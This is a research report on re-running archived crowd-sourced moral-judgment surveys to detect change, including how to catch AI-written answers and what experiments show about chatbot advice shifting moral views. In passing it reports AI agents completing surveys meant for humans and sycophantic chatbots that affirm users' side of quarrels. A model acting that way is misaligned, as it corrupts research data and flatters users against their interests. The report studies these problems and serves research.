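The easiest safeguard is to ask raters not to use AI. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin told one group that the study needed the opinions of real people, and asked them to agree to answer without AI. They flagged nobody in that group, compared with 8 percent in the ordinary survey, although with 50 people in each the difference could be due to chance. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, directly asking workers not to use language models and showing them the text as an image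 cut estimated use from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. A vaguer request to use "your own words" had little effect.

Simply asking for human answers only also stops some automated agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey with and without this request. Google's agent refused every time. Anthropic's completed 17 of 30 attempts without the request and none of 30 with it, while Perplexity's completed 21 without it and 7 with it. Agents that finished the survey nearly always disclosed that they were AI when asked directly.

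In the summarising study, only 11 of the 31 workers identified as model users by the strictest criteria admitted to using one. It is still worth asking about AI use at the end of a survey, with a promise that the answer will not affect payment, but researchers should not treat the result as an estimate of m.

Keystroke records provide better evidence, but only where participants type. A moral survey could ask raters to explain one of their verdicts in a sentence or two. Writing tempts people to use a chatbot, though, so the question might increase the behaviour it is meant to detect. The question should come after all the verdicts, and the researcher could give it to a random half of the raters to see how it affects the results. Before agreeing to take part, participants should know that their keystrokes will be recorded, as they did in Xu and Malkin's study.

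Xu and Malkin advise against blocking copy and paste. When they tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 percent of participants gave irrelevant or one-word answers to questions that called for more.

Platforms offer their own checks for answers written by models. Prolific (2026) says that its newest check covers every type of question, including multiple choice, and detected five AI agents with complete accuracy in the company's tests. Covering multiple choice is useful for a moral survey, which may have no written answers to inspect, but these claims come from the company that sells the check. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to evade them.

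Supervised sessions give the most protection against answers written by models. Raters can answer in a laboratory or speak their verdicts aloud on a video call, which Rilla and colleagues suggest. These sessions are expensive and raise privacy concerns. They also add another difference from the archived data, because people may judge more kindly or more sternly when someone is watching.

A researcher could therefore assign a random part of the sample to supervised sessions and compare their verdicts with those of the unsupervised raters. If models supply 9 percent of the unsupervised verdicts and differ from people by 10 points, the two groups should differ by 0.9 points. With 500 raters in each group, the margin of error for that difference is about 6 points. Detecting such a small effect would require many items, and the result would still combine model use with the effect of being watched.

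Removing raters flagged by the checks can change the makeup of the sample, as can removing raters who recognise an item. In the summarising study, workers' likelihood of using a model fell by about 0.18 percentage points with each year of age. Excluding suspected users would therefore make the sample slightly older, so the researcher should apply any demographic weights after the exclusions.

Because no check catches every model-assisted answer, researchers can also calculate how common such answers would have to be to explain a result. Suppose that 80 percent of the original raters blamed a group of posters, 74 percent of new raters do, and chatbots blame them 49 percent of the time. If people's views had not changed, the model-assisted share of new answers, m, would have to be (80 − 74) / (80 − 49), or about 19 percent. If researchers estimate from keystroke records that m is at most 9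 percent, the share of unaided raters who blame the posters is at most (74 − 0.09 × 49) / 0.91, or about 76.5 percent. At least 3.5 points of the fall would then need some other explanation.

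## What earlier repeat studies of moral judgment found

The closest precedents for re-administering a moral judgment dataset are studies in which psychologists gave people the same sacrificial dilemmas months or years apart. The studies found changes in different directions, and most of the changes whose sizes were reported are small.

### Three ways of comparing generations

Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, asked whether people are becoming more willing to harm one person to save several. They thought this likely because religion and people's concern for the feelings of others had declined in recent decades. They made three comparisons, each measuring a different mixture of age, period and cohort effects. In the table, A, P and C are the effects of a one-year increase in age, survey date and birth date, respectively.

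| Who was compared | What differs | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of different ages | Age and birth year | A − C | Older people endorsed sacrifice less |
| The same people, eight years apart | Age and survey year | A + P | No overall change |
| People of the same age, in an earlier and a later sample | Survey year and birth year | P + C | The later sample endorsed sacrifice more |

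The panel in the second row matters most. Its endorsement of sacrifice neither fell over eight years, as it should have if growing older turned people against sacrifice, nor rose, as it should have if the times had made everyone more accepting. The simplest explanation is that the age effect (A) and the period effect (P) are both close to zero. In that case the cohort effect (C) must be positive, which fits the other two rows. People born later would accept sacrifice more readily, and the average would rise as they replaced their elders, without anyone changing their mind.

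However, A + P is also zero if ageing lowers endorsement as fast as changes affecting people of all ages raise it, and the other two results would then follow even if C were zero. If trends are steady, the third comparison cannot rule this out, because P + C equals (A + P) − (A − C) and the first two results therefore already determine it. The third comparison is still a useful check on the samples.

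The generational explanation is still more likely, because the alternative requires two unrelated processes to cancel each other almost exactly. However, *The Consequentialist Scale*, a study with a Greek sample, reviews earlier research and reports that, with a few exceptions, older people give fewer utilitarian answers, and that this pattern appears across cultures. If the pattern recurs in countries with very different histories, ageing itself may be part of the cause, although many of those countries have also become less religious.

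The abstract gives the direction of each result but not its size, and a small panel could show "no overall change" despite a shift of several points. People whom researchers can still reach after eight years may be unusually settled. In the third comparison, two samples of the same age can differ in education, religion or how they came to take part.

Greater familiarity with trolley problems is a less convincing explanation. The problems may have become better known between the two samples, which could raise endorsement. But the panel members lived through the same years and had already answered the dilemmas once, and they did not become more accepting. Familiarity could therefore explain the difference only if it mainly affected young people.

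A change in the mix of countries could distort results more. The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?* describes a survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries about sacrificing a man on a footbridge. In the United States, 61 percent of participants found the sacrifice acceptable, compared with 56 percent in Ireland and 32 percent in China. Replacing a tenth of an American sample with Chinese participants would therefore lower approval by about 3 percentage points. A single survey cannot show change over time, although the newspaper presents these figures as a sign of how far views have shifted.

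If the change is generational, its cause is still unknown. Hannikainen and colleagues offer the hopeful explanation that younger people may be readier to question an intuitive rule against doing harm, because scores on tests of cognitive ability have risen over the generations. They also offer a gloomier one, based on earlier studies that linked utilitarian answers to Machiavellian and psychopathic traits and to difficulty in telling one's own emotions apart. The three comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations, since both predict the same answers.

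### Older Americans in 2014 and 2020

*Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Antoniou, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the design a re-administration would use. In 2014, the researchers tried out an online set of moral dilemmas on members of a long-running study of healthy ageing in San Francisco. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, they gave the same 24 dilemmas to members who had not taken part the first time. The analysis covers 125 people from 2014 and 133 from 2020, who averaged 76 years of age and nearly 18 years of education.

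Eight of the dilemmas concern personal rights, and the best outcome requires harming someone. In another eight, the best outcome conflicts with the rater's own interests, such as when deciding whether to donate money or keep it. In the last eight, it conflicts with loyalty to family or friends. The researchers counted each person's utilitarian responses and adjusted for age, gender and education.

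| Dilemmas | Change in number of utilitarian responses | 95% interval | Average change per dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | −0.39 | −1.17 to 0.38 | −1.6 points |
| The 8 on personal rights | −0.72 | −1.16 to −0.28 | −9 points |
| The other 16 | +0.33 | Not published | +2 points |

The last row is the first row minus the second. The average change across all 24 dilemmas passes an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points, since its 90 percent interval runs from about −4.3 to +1.0. A researcher who published only that average could claim that moral judgments had barely changed, even though one kind of judgment had apparently fallen by 9 points.

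Sampling chance is a poor explanation for the 9-point difference. The p-value is 0.001, and the researchers had registered the separate analysis of personal rights before collecting the 2020 answers. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six planned comparisons (responses, confidence and emotion, each for all the dilemmas and for personal rights alone).

It is less certain that the fall extends beyond these eight dilemmas. If true changes vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for personal-rights dilemmas in general is nearly 9 points, as large as the fall.

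One of the eight dilemmas also had a different meaning in 2020. It describes a worldwide epidemic that is killing millions, and asks whether to inject two people with two unknown substances, one deadly and one a cure, to find out which is which. This was far-fetched in 2014, but in spring 2020 the raters were living through an epidemic that was most dangerous to people their age, and they may have pictured themselves receiving the injection. If support for this dilemma alone fell by 40 points, it would account for 0.40 of the 0.72, and the average fall on the other seven would be under 5 points. Repeating the analysis without this dilemma would be an easy way to check how much it contributed.

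The raters' racial makeup also changed, from 97 percent white in 2014 to 86 percent in 2020, and the researchers did not adjust for race. But this can explain very little of the fall in utilitarian responses. Because the share who were not white rose by only 11 points, those participants would have to give about 6.5 fewer utilitarian responses than white participants to produce the whole fall (0.72 / 0.11), and the typical total in 2014 was only about 5.5. A more believable gap of one response would account for 0.11 of the 0.72 fall.

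The effect of payment is harder to assess. Participants in 2014 received a $20 gift card, while those in 2020 received nothing because the researchers could not get ethical approval for payment in time. People who will work through 24 unpleasant dilemmas for free may be more public-spirited than people who do it for $20, or may just have more time during a lockdown. Antoniou and colleagues say the direction of any such bias is unknown. The instructions and the look of the questionnaire also differed, and nobody in 2020 was randomly assigned the old version, so there is no way to measure the effect of these differences.

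Any lack of care in the paid group would not explain the fall, although more people failed the comprehension questions in 2014 than in 2020 (12 compared with 5). Careless answers pull a percentage towards 50, and the 2014 figure was further from 50 than the 2020 figure. Putting the people who failed back into the analysis made hardly any difference.

The second wave excluded the 2014 participants, so nobody in it had judged these dilemmas for the same researchers before. This reduced familiarity, though some participants may have known similar problems from elsewhere. It also widened the margin of error and meant that the study could not show whether any individual had changed their mind.

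Because the second group was made up of new people of the same age, they were also born later, around 1944 on average compared with 1937. Hannikainen and colleagues' third comparison was of the same kind but had the opposite result. If later generations were steadily more accepting of sacrifice, the 2020 group should have endorsed slightly more of it. Either the trend does not hold among people born before 1950, or something else outweighed it.

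Antoniou and colleagues suggest that the pandemic explains the drop in utilitarian responses. They had predicted a drop on the theory that thoughts of death make people hold more firmly to common-sense rules. They had also predicted more confidence and stronger emotion, but neither rating changed. Within the 2020 group, people worried about the virus answered much like those who were not. This is weak evidence against the pandemic explanation, because every participant had taken at least two precautions, so nobody was really unaffected.

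They also argue that the effect is too large to be explained by a general trend or by small differences in the task. Their confidence seems misplaced, because in the Moral Machine dilemmas about a criminal and a dog, gaps well above 9 points appeared when recruitment and presentation changed.

### The same people before and during the pandemic

Francis and McNabb (2022), in *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19*, found no such fall. In August 2019, they had asked 107 people on Prolific about 14 sacrificial dilemmas for a study of consistency. They invited the same people back in April 2020, when 83 took part, and again that September and October, when 73 did. Most lived in the United Kingdom. Participants accepted the sacrifice in 65 percent of dilemmas before the pandemic, 64 percent in April and 68 percent in the autumn, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores also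 did not change on a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes, which includes impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

The small sample alone does not explain the disagreement. The same people answered each time, so if their scores on two occasions correlate at around 0.6, which is a guess, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points. A fall of 9 points should have been visible.

Antoniou and colleagues discuss an early version of this study and give two reasons why it might have missed a real change. People may repeat the answers they gave a few months before in order to appear consistent. These participants were also about 36 on average, which put them in much less danger from the virus. The first reason is plausible, since a dilemma about a runaway trolley is easy to remember. The second would be more persuasive if worry had made a difference among the older adults.

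A simpler explanation for both results may be that people became less willing to violate personal rights between 2014 and the summer of 2019. Comparing the two samples of older adults, which were six years apart, would reveal that change, but Francis and McNabb began only months before the outbreak and would have missed it. The pandemic need not have affected either result. The difference in payment would also be consistent with both results, because Francis and McNabb paid their participants in every round.

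The same participants rated how wrong 20 pandemic-related behaviours were, including hoarding and failing to keep one's distance. Francis and McNabb conclude that such behaviours had taken on a new moral significance. This is probably true, since few people in 2019 would have seen anything wrong with visiting their grandparents. But the researchers did not ask these questions in 2019, so they inferred the change rather than measured it.

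### Describing photographs in 2018 and 2020

*It's About Time* (Christoforou, Barlas and Otterbacher, 2021) did not study moral judgment, but it shows what can happen when researchers give crowd workers an old annotation task again. In the original task, run in December 2018, US workers described 597 photographs of faces. Everyone pictured wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Three workers each typed ten short tags for every photograph. The researchers repeated the task in May and June 2020 with the same photographs, pay and quality checks, on the same platform, which had changed owners in between. They collected about 17,700 usable tags in the first wave and 17,200 in the second.

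Tags such as "overweight" appeared on 43 of the photographs (7 percent) in 2018 and on 77 (13 percent) in 2020. The total number of tags naming a race hardly changed, but workers named race more often when the person was Black and less often when the person was white. Their words for skin also changed, from ones like "dark" and "pale" to "black", "brown" and "white".

Christoforou and colleagues connect these changes to weight gain in lockdown and to the protests over racial discrimination, though they make no firm causal claim. One problem with this explanation is that tags about symptoms and general health, which a pandemic should have affected most directly, did not become significantly more common. Different people also did the tagging in each wave, and the researchers did not know whether the second group came from places where the protests were more intense.

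The statistical tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat every tag as independent. One worker could describe 20 photographs and contribute 200 tags. If tags from the same worker have a correlation of just 0.02, and every worker contributed all 200, the test statistics should be less than half as large as those published. The increase in "overweight" tags would no longer be significant, but the larger shifts in words for race and skin still would be.

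Overall, the two sets of descriptions were very similar. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.02 between the year and whether a tag concerns health, identity or something else, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect connection).

Free descriptions can vary far more than choices between "wrong" and "not wrong", so these numbers do not apply to moral surveys. They are more relevant to the written parts of the old datasets. For example, if new workers wrote rules of thumb for the Social Chemistry situations, they might express the same attitudes in different words, and a word count would show a change.

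### How large a change to plan for

The 9-point fall among older Americans over six years is the largest change in moral judgment that any of these studies measured. The average over all their dilemmas moved by less than 2 points. The Prolific participants' judgments moved by at most 3 points over about 14 months, and the Mechanical Turk workers who answered questions about moral foundations before and after the outbreak showed no systematic change.

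For a gap of five to eight years, a researcher might therefore plan for an average change of no more than a few points, and perhaps 10 points on a particular kind of item. This is a rough guess from a handful of studies, most of them about killing one person to save others. Judgments of everyday acts may change more, especially where circumstances have altered the act itself, as the pandemic did with visiting grandparents.

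Changes of this size are hard to detect in most of the archives. With 50 raters in each wave, a 9-point change on a single Social Chemistry rule would usually be missed, but it should be detectable on the 20 Scruples pairs that received many judgments. Averaging over all 400 Social Chemistry rules would also make a 5-point change detectable, but probably not a 2-point change.

The most recent answers in these studies date from October 2020, before chatbots were widely used, so the studies give some idea of how much moral judgments change without them. If a survey today found that approval of some kind of act had fallen by 9 points since 2020, the drop would be no faster than the change among older Americans between 2014 and 2020, so its speed alone would be no reason to suspect AI.

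## Designing a full re-administration and judging whether AI caused a change

The 400 Social Chemistry rules with 50 raters each can be re-administered more faithfully than any other archived moral dataset, so they suit a worked example. Nobody has run the study below, and its results are invented.

The researcher picks 200 of the 400 rules at random, 50 from each of the four original sources, without looking at how far the archived raters agreed. New raters answer the archived question about what portion of people would agree with each rule, so any drift would be in people's beliefs about other people's views. An answer of "about 75–90 percent" or "over 90 percent" counts as expecting wide agreement. In a separate block at the end, raters give their own opinions, which have no archived counterpart but give later studies a baseline.

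Each of the 200 rules needs 50 judgments and each rater judges 40 rules, so every arm (a group that gets one version of the survey) needs 200 × 50 / 40 = 250 raters. The percentages in the table are averages over the rules, calculated after weighting the new raters to match the archived ones on sex, age and education.

| Group | Platform | Wording | Raters | Answers expecting wide agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
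| Archive, 2019–2020 | Mechanical Turk | Original | 100 | 72% |
| Arm A, today | Mechanical Turk | Original | 250 | 62% |
| Arm B, today | Prolific | Original | 250 | 64% |
| Arm C, today | Prolific | Paraphrase | 250 | 66% |

Payments to raters are modest. Chen and colleagues paid each participant £1.95 for a survey with a median length of 14 minutes. If rating 40 short rules takes about as long, paying 750 raters the same amount would cost about £1,460, excluding platform fees, training and replacements for people who fail attention checks.

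### What each comparison identifies

Arm A keeps the original platform and wording, so its 10-point drop from the archived result can't come from a change of website or a redesigned form. It could still come from drift, a different workforce on Mechanical Turk, rules that now mean something else, or chatbots answering for raters.

The 2-point gap between arms A and B measures how the platforms differ today, including any difference in carelessness or chatbot use. It doesn't show whether they differed in 2020. If they differed by the same amount then, the 10-point fall from the archive to arm A is the better estimate. If the gap appeared later because answers on Mechanical Turk got worse, the 8-point fall from the archive to arm B is better. The researcher should report both.

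Prolific raters are randomly assigned to arm B or arm C, so the 2-point gap between those arms is due to the wording or to chance. Researchers still have to judge whether the paraphrases restore what the rules meant in 2020.

If the amount of agreement raters generally expect varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error is about 2.6 points for a comparison with the archive and 2.1 points for a comparison between two new arms. Weighting increases both margins slightly. The platform and wording gaps are therefore about as large as chance alone could produce, while the falls from the archive are much larger than that.

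Suppose the checks for model use suggest that chatbots wrote at most 9 percent of the answers on Prolific, and that chatbots given the same questions predict wide agreement half the time. The figure for unaided raters in arm C would then be at most (66 − 0.09 × 50) / 0.91, or 67.6 percent. That leaves a fall of about 4 points from the archive. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but drift and unrecorded differences between the old and new raters remain possible explanations.

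### What to decide before collecting answers

A researcher who sees the results first can usually find a reason to prefer one exclusion rule or one set of weights. The order of analysis should therefore be fixed in advance:

1. Exclude raters who fail the checks.
2. Test whether the rules relate to one another as they did in the archive.
3. Estimate the raw change in arms A and B separately, with a model that allows for differences between raters and between rules.
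4. Apply the demographic weights.
5. Compare the platforms and the wordings.
6. Recalculate the change under low and high assumptions about familiarity and model-assisted answers.
7. Test whether the average change is smaller than the chosen limit, then look for individual rules that have changed, correcting for the number of tests.

With a limit of 5 points, an estimated average change between about −2.8 and +2.8 would pass the equivalence test.

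Preregistration means lodging a dated plan in a public registry before the data arrive. For this study, the plan should settle:

- the 200 rules, their paraphrases and the anchor items
- the population that the weights represent
- how to score the answers, and the smallest change that would matter
- who counts as a careless rater, and how to treat people who recognise a rule
- whether arm A or arm B supplies the main result, and what would change that choice, such as checks flagging more than a fifth of arm A
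- the range of assumptions about model-assisted answers
- which rules AI advice should have affected, and in which direction

It also helps to run the planned analysis on made-up data first. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that they mistakenly registered a multilevel analysis for data that had only one level, and had to use a different analysis. A trial run would probably have caught the error.

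### Which results allow which conclusions

| Result | What the researcher may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| All three new arms fall below the archive by similar amounts | Present-day raters answer differently on both platforms and with both wordings, so drift is a serious possibility | Unrecorded differences between old and new raters, and the cause of any drift |
| Only arm A differs from the archive | The evidence for drift is weak, because answers on Mechanical Turk may have changed in quality | Whether a platform difference hides drift in arms B and C |
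| Arms B and C differ from the archive, but arm A doesn't | The platform probably explains the difference | Whether careless or model-written answers hide drift in arm A |
| Arms A and B differ from the archive, but arm C matches it | The wording has probably aged | Whether the paraphrases added something new |
| The fall disappears under the high assumption about model use | The study cannot separate drift from chatbot answers | The true rate of chatbot use |
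| The average passes the equivalence test, and changes vary little between rules | The answers to these rules have changed little | Whether opposite effects cancelled, and whether other rules have changed |
| The average passes, but some rules rise and others fall | The average hides changes in particular answers | Whether opinions or meanings changed |
| The average neither passes nor differs reliably from zero | The study was too small to tell | Everything else |

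None of these results would show that AI caused a change.

### The missing earlier trend

One archived wave and one new wave can't show when a change began. The 4-point fall that remains in the example could have started in 2010, with the pandemic or with the release of ChatGPT, and the data would be the same. Politics or the replacement of older people by younger ones could explain the fall as well as AI could.

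An earlier wave would narrow the possibilities. Suppose a survey had found 75 percent in 2014, 72 percent in 2020 and 64 percent in 2026. At the earlier rate of decline, the 2026 figure would have been 69 percent, so the fall is 5 points larger than expected. But an error in either early wave changes the projection. With 100 raters in each early wave and 250 in the new one, the margin of error on that 5-point gap is itself about 5 points, nearly twice the margin on a simple difference between two waves.

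With only two early data points, researchers also can't tell whether the trend was steady. They would need three or more to see how much it normally varies. A wave from 2021 or early 2022 would be especially useful because it would come after the pandemic began but before ChatGPT was released.

Social Chemistry has only one wave of ratings from before 2022. Researchers gave a different set of 24 dilemmas to older San Franciscans in both 2014 and 2020, and repeating it in 2026 would give three equally spaced waves. But the 2020 wave took place during the pandemic, which may explain any change from 2014.

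### Why chatbot users make a poor comparison group

A new survey could ask raters how often they use chatbots and compare heavy users with people who never use them. But people choose whether to use chatbots, so the two groups could differ even if AI changed no one's views. Suppose AI has no effect, and 60 percent of under-35s approve of an action compared with 40 percent of older people. If the two age groups are equally large, and 80 percent of the younger group and 30 percent of the older group use chatbots, about 55 percent of users will approve compared with 44 percent of non-users.

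Researchers can adjust for age, but not easily for why someone turned to a chatbot. According to Cheng and colleagues, nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice. Those who ask may quarrel more than those who don't, or be more eager to hear that they were right.

It is better to compare changes over time:

estimated effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

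This removes any fixed difference between the groups. It requires earlier answers from the same people, or at least from the same kinds of people, and it assumes that the groups would have changed equally without AI. Non-users also have some exposure to AI, since they talk to friends who use chatbots and read text that chatbots wrote. If AI has shifted their views too, the formula will understate its effect.

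### Comparison items

The researcher can also compare changes between subjects in the archived rules. If AI advice has changed people's views, the effect should be larger on subjects that people discuss with chatbots, such as when to forgive a partner, than on subjects like running a blender at 5am. Subtracting the change on the second kind of rule from the change on the first removes anything that affects both equally, such as a general shift in strictness or a more lenient group of raters.

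With 100 rules of each kind, and true changes that vary between rules with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two average changes would be a little under 4 points. The study could therefore detect the difference between a 7-point fall on relationship rules and a 2-point fall on the others. But lockdowns also affected relationships more than the subjects of the other rules, such as blenders, so the pandemic could produce the same pattern.

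Experiments can guide the choice of comparison items. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. In these studies, ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice, but some decisions were resistant, particularly those based on negative emotions. Rules about disgusting or frightening acts may therefore be good comparison items.

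A more demanding test uses the direction of the change. For each rule i:

change(i) = c + k × (chatbot answer(i) − archived answer(i)) + error

A positive k means people's answers have moved towards those of chatbots. But the change and the gap both depend on the archived answer. If the archive overstated agreement with a rule by 7 points by chance, the change and the gap will both be 7 points too low, and k will come out positive even if AI had no effect. The researcher can avoid this by randomly splitting the archived raters in half and using one half to calculate the change and the other to calculate the gap.

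Even then, a positive k would not prove that AI influenced people. Developers train chatbots on recent human writing, so people and chatbots could both have followed the same change in public opinion. Chatbots may also answer a bare survey question differently from how they advise people in conversation, as an experiment on donations (described below) found.

### Experiments on moral advice from AI

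Random assignment avoids these problems, and several teams have used it to test whether AI advice can change a moral judgment. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed US residents a ChatGPT answer for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them to judge a trolley dilemma. The experiment took place in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Among those asked whether to push a man off a bridge, 63 percent approved after advice in favour and 25 percent after advice against. Across the experiment, 80 percent said they would have given the same judgment without the advice.

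The 38-point gap probably overstates the effect on people in general. The researchers had planned to analyse only participants who could correctly identify the adviser and the advice, which left 767 of 1,851. People who ignored the advice were presumably more likely to fail that test. The study also had no group without advice, so the gap measures the difference between people given opposite recommendations.

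*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) describes a second experiment, from May 2023, with 1,269 participants who passed the same test. When ChatGPT's advice included arguments, 70 percent approved after advice in favour and 27 percent after advice against. Without the arguments, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice as a way out of a hard choice. If so, the effect might not last, because participants who followed a bare recommendation had no new reason to remember.

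More recent experiments use conversations. The table gives the main results, including those with a follow-up. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Study | People analysed | What the AI did | Immediate result | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 | Affirmed the user's side of a real quarrel, or didn't | Users felt 1.03 points more in the right, on a 7-point scale | Not measured |
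| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | 124 | Argued from moral rules, or from consequences | d = 0.90 and 0.98 | d = 0.53 and 0.73 |
| Teng and colleagues, arguing for leniency | 47 | Discussed immoral acts | Ratings fell 0.50 points, on a 9-point scale | Down 0.67 from the start |
| Teng and colleagues, arguing for strictness | 26 | The same | Ratings rose 1.25 points | Up 1.48 from the start |
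| Maier and colleagues | 572, including advisers | Discussed a charity donation | No reliable change in donations | Not measured |

Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues discussed their own quarrels, and those who had talked to the affirming chatbot were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the author of a Reddit post that the forum had condemned. Reading an affirming reply made them feel 2.07 and 1.55 points more in the right than reading a reply that agreed with the forum. Telling participants that the reply came from a person made no significant difference. These effects are large, but they concern people's views of their own side of a quarrel, whereas raters in a re-administration judge strangers.

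Warnings may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a study of 2,800 people in which different labels appeared above a chatbot that always took the user's side. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

Lyu and colleagues came closer to measuring general moral views. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Half the dilemmas set a harmful act against a greater benefit, and in the other half the harm was not worth it. The method, called process dissociation, uses both halves to calculate two scores:

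U = P(reject harm, when not worth it) − P(reject harm, when worth it)

D = P(reject harm, when worth it) / (1 − U)

U measures sensitivity to consequences, and D measures a tendency to reject harm regardless of them. Someone who rejects 9 of the 10 pointless harms and 5 of the 10 beneficial ones scores 0.4 on U and about 0.83 on D.

People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on D and lower on U than those who had talked to the consequence-based one. Two weeks later, 59 percent of the gap in D and 74 percent of the gap in U remained. A second experiment, with 274 people and no follow-up, included a group without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised D by 0.77 standard deviations and the consequence-based one raised U by 0.67.

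Lyu and colleagues interpret the two-week result as internalisation, but it may partly reflect memory, since participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot. Each participant had also exchanged about 49 messages with the chatbot, which was built to argue for one moral theory, so the experience was very different from an ordinary request for advice.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also retested the original scenarios, with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Their chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness when it was below. Regression to the mean would move the ratings in the same directions. Ratings of scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change on average, but the first ratings of these scenarios averaged near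 the midpoint, so increases and decreases could have cancelled out. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also describe the effect as growing over two weeks, though the ratings after the chat and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* makes this less likely. One of its experiments tried to induce this behavior in 752 people judging a dilemma about animal research and found no evidence of an effect. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, researchers at another institution measured the participants' moral views in a seemingly unrelated study. Experiments on AI advice could take this stricter precaution.

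*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large effect on behaviour. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average they gave £25.80 after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 without advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants still rated the chatbot as much more convincing than the human adviser.

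The chatbot may still have had an effect, since the 95 percent interval for its effect compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues attribute this difference to the model adapting to the user.

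### From one conversation to a whole population

The experiments show that AI advice can change a moral judgment, and two small ones suggest that the change can last for two weeks. Whether it has changed a country's judgments depends on several other quantities:

population shift = share of people who get advice × lean of the advice × effect of one-sided advice × fraction that lasts

The lean is the share of advice favouring one side minus the share favouring the other. The 38-point gap in the first Krügel experiment implies an effect of 19 points in each direction, if both kinds of advice have equally strong effects. Suppose 30 percent of people ask about a subject, 60 percent of the advice favours one side and 40 percent the other, and half the effect lasts. The population would shift by 0.3 × 0.2 × 19 × 0.5, or about 0.6 points, which is too small for the worked study to detect. If all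 the advice favoured one side, the shift would be almost 3 points.

Chatbot advice on moral dilemmas often favors neither side by much. ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to the trolley question in 2022, and Krügel and colleagues report that it later stopped recommending either option. A chatbot that adapts to each user may confirm opposite views in different people, which could make them more certain without changing the average rating.

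The fraction that lasts is also uncertain. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, many participants moved back towards their original position within the same session, especially those with a human adviser. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people through a month of assigned conversations with AI. A chatbot designed to seek a relationship with the user improved mood at first, but the benefit shrank with repetition. That study measured well-being, so moral views may behave differently. Repeated advice could also have a cumulative effect that no single session reveals, and people could pass the advice on to others who never use a chatbot.

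### Repeating old datasets or starting a new panel

A researcher with a limited budget could instead recruit a new panel, a group of people who answer the same questions every year or so, and record their AI use from the start. A panel shows which individuals have changed, while a repeat of Social Chemistry compares two different groups of people. In every wave, the researcher can ask how people understand each item, retest some of them after two weeks, and collect chat records from those who consent, which should be more reliable than asking people how often they use a chatbot. The researcher could also encourage a random part of the panel to discuss their disputes with a chatbot, or pay a random part to stop using chatbots for a month.

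A panel that starts in 2026 has no answers from before chatbots, so it would miss most of the change if that happened between 2023 and 2025. Paying some members to stop using AI would measure the effect of a break, which may be small if earlier advice has already settled their views. People also drop out of panels, and Lyu and colleagues lost 21 percent of their participants over three waves in three weeks. A panel that lost a fifth of its members between yearly waves would have 41 percent left after four years, and the heaviest chatbot users might leave at a different rate from the rest.

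The archived datasets are worth repeating because only they can supply the missing baseline, and because many later tests are built on them. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets for testing the moral judgments of language models and traced most of them back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry. If some of the original labels no longer match what people think, many later tests have the same problem. Clausen and colleagues, however, argue that building on these three sources has repeated their shortcomings, and they recommend collecting new datasets independently. A repeat would also inherit those shortcomings, including the reliance on Reddit and American crowd workers.

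The panel deserves most of the money for studying what AI is doing to moral judgment, because no number of repeats can show who used a chatbot or what people thought in 2014. A single repeat is still worth its small cost, and the two projects can share their first wave. The 250 Prolific raters who answer the original wording could agree to further surveys, and several hundred more people could join them. Their answers to the 200 rules would provide both the comparison with 2020 and the panel's baseline. At Chen and colleagues' rate of pay, paying 1,000 people for four surveys a year would cost about £7,800, and more if the researcher pays people extra to stay.
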